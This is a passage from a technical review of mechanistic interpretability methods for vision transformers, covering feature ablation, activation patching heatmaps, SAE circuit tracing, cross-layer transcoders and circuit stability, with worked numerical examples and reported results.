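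The results for text are the most relevant to the watermark. CLIP can misidentify an object that has the wrong word written on it. Suppressing 495 text-related features in the last layer raised accuracy on three sets of such pictures from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. As a group, the features clearly influence these mistakes. But because so many are involved, suppressing a single watermark feature for the dog photograph might have little effect even if CLIP did use the watermark.

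The opposite problem arises when one feature already represents the predicted class. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) permanently weakened the final-layer weights most closely tied to a "church" feature. In ResNet-18, a convolutional network, this reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero with little effect on the other nine classes, and the method worked similarly well on a ViT-B/16. This large effect reveals little about which properties of the building made the model choose "church".

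### How an intervention can mislead

Features that occur together are hard to change separately. *From Activation to Intervention* notes that texture and colour features can be active in the same image patches. Their directions can also overlap. In the SAE example, the fur direction was (0.8, 0.6) and the watermark direction was (0, 1). Removing 5 units of fur lowers the token's value along the watermark direction by 5 × 0.6 = 3, which would also affect a later layer that uses the watermark direction. Similarly, repainting the fur in an image can change its colour, texture and outline together.

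*From Activation to Intervention* checked what an intervention changes by running the decoded pictures back through the model. It changed class-token features indirectly, through groups of patch features, and the target moved in the intended direction in 87.0% of cases. Changing single patch features was considerably less reliable. Some of the failures in both tests may come from the program that draws the pictures.

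Later layers can also compensate for a removal. In Gandelsman and colleagues' experiments on CLIP neurons, accuracy fell much less when later layers could respond. LayerNorm is one cause, because it amplifies whatever is left, as Zhang (2026) explains in *Sparse but Not Simpler*. In the earlier example with two attention heads, removing one doubled the other's contribution from 0.5 to 1.

Zhang limits this by not letting the divisor fall below its value in the original run. With this limit, the second head in the example still contributes 0.5, and removing the first lowers the logit by the full 1.5. Without it, removing the first head lowers the logit by 1, which is the real effect of the removal. Comparing the two runs shows how much of the head's effect LayerNorm hides, but it doesn't detect compensation by other heads or MLPs. To test for a backup feature, the researcher can remove the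 original feature and its suspected backup together.

Changing a feature may also create activations that never occur in normal use. A fur feature at zero is normal by itself, but may not be alongside a strong "dog face" feature. Copying the fur activations from a photograph of a short-haired dog avoids an artificial value, though the combination may still be unusual. The choice of replacement can affect the conclusion. Zhang compared circuits in ordinary and pruned models. For one heavily pruned model, the difference in circuit size was no longer clear when removed parts received activations from other images instead of their own average activations.

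Adding back the reconstruction error creates a different problem. If the SAE feature captures only half of the watermark's effect, the other half stays in the token after the feature is removed. The logit then barely changes, and the watermark looks harmless. One can check for this by removing the error while leaving the features in place, which measures the error's own contribution. If this changes the output more than removing the watermark feature does, a null result for that feature is weak evidence that the watermark doesn't matter.

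### Heatmaps from activation patching

Activation patching can also locate evidence. In *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) insert internal activations to avoid the redundancy problem of covering one patch at a time. They argue that showing one patch on a blank image isn't a good alternative, because the patch then lacks the context in which the model normally processes it.

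The CAAP method runs the model on the photograph and on a blank image. For each patch, it replaces the blank image's activations at that patch and its immediate neighbours with those from the photograph. It does this in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, which would be the first 8 in ViT-B/16. The class token then collects information from the mixed activations, and the resulting score for "dog" becomes the patch's value in the heatmap.

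Izadi and colleagues chose the cut-off because attention in the early layers goes increasingly to patches of the same object, while later layers mix in more of the background. To avoid a separate run for every patch, they give each patch its own class token, which can attend only to the mixture for that patch, so one additional pass through the network produces all the scores.

The CAAP paper reports better deletion, insertion and localization results on four large ViTs than methods including relevance propagation and a gradient method with LibraGrad's repair. CAAP measures whether a patch's activations are enough to raise the score in an otherwise blank context. Two patches of fur can therefore both look important even if the model could make the same prediction without either one. Subtracting the blank image's score would also reveal patches that count against the class, which TransMM hides.

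The activations still contain information from elsewhere in the photograph. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the neurons that cause the high-norm tokens are in layer 6, which is within CAAP's range of layers. A patch of empty lawn could therefore get a high score if its token stores information about the dog.

### From the deciding feature back to earlier ones

If the strongest feature in the last layer simply means "dog", the features that activated it provide the useful explanation. Kim and colleagues trace these with their residual replacement model, which describes the residual stream at every layer by its SAE features. The model has links only between neighbouring layers and includes a node for the reconstruction error at each layer.

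The score of a link from an earlier feature u to a later feature d is

link = (change in the output per unit of d) × (change in d per unit of u) × (u − median of u)

Suppose the output rises by 0.5 for each unit of the "dog" feature, and the "dog" feature rises by 0.4 for each unit of fur. With a fur activation of 5 and a median of zero, the fur–dog link scores 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 1.0. If the "dog" feature rises by 0.1 for each unit of grass and the grass activation is 3, the grass–dog link scores 0.5 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.15.

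To find a circuit, the method selects the k most important features in the last layer. In the layer before, it selects the k features with the strongest total links to those already chosen, and it repeats this step down to the first layer. An older approach ranks features by their effect through all later features, including ones outside the circuit. Kim and colleagues also average each feature over all tokens, which reduces the calculation to a few seconds per image. Averaging makes the circuit easier to read but removes information about where each feature appeared, so fur on the dog and a furry rug behind it are combined into one activation.

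The 94.1% that features accounted for in an ordinary ViT comes from these circuits. The table compares that figure with the percentages for other ways of choosing the features.

| Circuit | Output preserved by the circuit alone | Output lost without the circuit | Fall in later circuit features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 78.1 | 35.6 |
| Ranked by total effect | 64.9 | 94.2 | 46.9 |
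| Ranked by links | 74.2 | 93.4 | 48.6 |
| Ranked by links, repaired gradients | 94.1 | 99.6 | 54.5 |

Repairing the gradients with LibraGrad gives the largest improvement. Removing random features already destroys 78.1% of the output, so the loss of output is less impressive than it looks. The last column measures how much the circuit's later features weaken when its features in an earlier layer are removed. Even in the best version, they weaken by 54.5% on average, so nearly half of their activation remains. That remainder must come from other features, the reconstruction error or compensation.

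The published diagrams show only three features per layer. In one for a Granny Smith apple, layers 0 to 5 mainly contain features for green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and for round fruits in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9 and dominates the decision. Many strongly linked features have similar directions, so the circuit partly traces the residual stream carrying the same information forward. The 94.1% is an average over many circuit sizes, with values above 100% cut off, and it doesn't mean that three features per layer preserve that much of the output.

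Kim and colleagues also examined seven ImageNet classes known to have misleading cues, using one picture per class. In the circuit for "freight car", the deciding feature drew on features for containers, wheels and graffiti. They then removed the misleading feature for each class and measured how well the model could separate pictures of the real object from pictures containing only the cue. The score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, a method that analyses all the training images of a class, scored 0.917.

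This is good evidence that the graffiti feature affected pictures other than the one in the diagram. But the researchers already knew which cues to look for, so the experiment shows that a circuit can confirm a suspected cue. Finding an unsuspected one would require interpreting every feature in the circuit correctly.

Three features per layer may also be too few for some decisions. *From Activation to Intervention* traced class-token features in bird photographs back to patch features in the preceding layer. Steering a target class-token feature through its patch features was consistently more selective than following the plain gradient once the steering combined at least 32 patch features, and the visible changes kept growing up to about 128. In one example, the highest-ranked patch feature was of the "elsewhere" kind that Fel and colleagues described, so even a correct link may lead to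 a feature that is active away from its cause.

### Tracing with cross-layer transcoders

Cross-layer transcoders predict each MLP's output from sparse features in that layer and all earlier ones, which makes it possible to divide the output among the layers that helped to predict it. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained them on CLIP and then ran the model with the predictions in place of the real MLP outputs. These are the accuracies (in %) for ViT-B/32 with up to 128 active features per token:

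| MLP outputs replaced | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 80.42 |
| Class token, all layers | 61.74 | 80.86 |
| All tokens, last five layers | 62.08 | 80.44 |
| All tokens, all layers | 51.12 | 68.90 |

Errors in the patch tokens evidently accumulate when the replacement starts early. ViT-B/16 lost less accuracy, falling from 84.34% to 80.94% on ImageNet-100 when everything was replaced. The good results for the class token come from an easier test. Gandelsman and colleagues had already found that replacing the direct contributions of all MLPs with averages lowers CLIP's accuracy by only a few points, so a rough substitute for the class token's MLP outputs might also do little harm.

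The transcoders attributed most of each patch token's MLP output to features from the same layer, while the class token's output drew on many layers. To check this, Chatzoudis and colleagues removed the highest-scoring layer's share from the predicted output of the final MLP. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 80.54% to 74.94%, while keeping only the top four layers gave 80.56%. On CIFAR-100, keeping four layers gave 59.96%, hardly better than removing the top one (59.68%), so the concentration of influence in a few layers is less clear on that dataset.

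These results show the contributions of whole layers, not individual features such as fur. The transcoders also leave out attention, which carries information about the fur from the patches to the class token. Kim and colleagues' gradients pass through attention, but their links don't identify which head or MLP was responsible. Someone tracing the dog photograph would still have to combine the feature links with the contributions of the attention heads. A cross-layer transcoder can also link an early feature directly to something the original model computes in several steps, so its links are hypotheses to test in that model.

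### How small and stable circuits are

Zhang's circuits suggest that a class decision involves thousands of parts. Each circuit covers one of 100 ImageNet classes in DeiT-III and has to reproduce the model's decisions about that class across many images while every part outside the circuit is held at its average value. The parts are ordinary units such as attention queries and MLP neurons. On average, a circuit needed 15.0% of the model's 74,160 parts, or about 11,000.

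Before they were trimmed to a common standard, these large circuits agreed with their own model on about 90% of the evaluation images across the tested models, compared with at most 67.9% for random circuits of the same size. Zhang also deleted 70% of the model's weights. Restoring deleted weights inside a class's own circuit reversed most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere.

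At least 90% of the circuits share a core of 2.66% of all parts, about 14 times as many as chance would give. A feature's presence in the circuit for "dog" is therefore weak evidence that it distinguishes dogs from sheep, so tracing the difference between the dog and sheep logits is also worthwhile.

Zhang mainly asked whether deleting weights (pruning) makes a ViT's decisions simpler. Pruning made the weights more modular, but the circuits became slightly larger, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points in the main comparison. This result depended strongly on the extraction method. Without the limit on LayerNorm, circuits from the original model lost far more accuracy than those from the most heavily pruned models, which made the pruned circuits look smaller. A statement about a circuit's size therefore needs to specify how faithfully the circuit reproduces the model and what replaced the missing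 parts.

Circuits made of SAE features can also be unstable because of the top-k rule. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied this in Pythia, a family of language models. Suppose an SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and three candidates score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If removing an earlier feature lowers the second score by 0.2, a standard graph predicts that the second feature will fall from 3.0 to 2.8. In fact, the second feature drops to 0, and the third jumps from 0 to 2.9.

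On five public pairs of top-k SAEs, removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When that happened, features that switched on or off accounted for most of the change. In a pair of SAEs that used ReLU without top-k, they accounted for only about 5%. Li's alternative adds the predicted changes to every score and then reapplies the top-k rule. On one pair, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

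Although the corrected graph predicted features better, it predicted the model's output worse than the standard graph in a grammar test, because features that switched on or off implied a larger change than the model underwent. A circuit diagram can therefore change substantially while the model's behaviour hardly changes. Li also found that a graph lost many of its links when transferred to an SAE trained from a different random seed. Most of the lost links were to features just below the cut-off.

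Li's experiments did not include ViTs, so the percentages may not apply to them. But Kim and colleagues' SAEs do use the top-k rule, and their links rely on gradients taken before any change. Averaging over tokens might smooth out some of the jumps. For a single photograph, a researcher can easily check the link from fur to "dog" directly by removing the fur feature, running the model to the layer with the "dog" feature and encoding the new activations there. If the "dog" feature weakens about as much as the link predicts, and a comparable link appears with an SAE trained from another seed, the link is much less likely to be an artifact of the cut-off.
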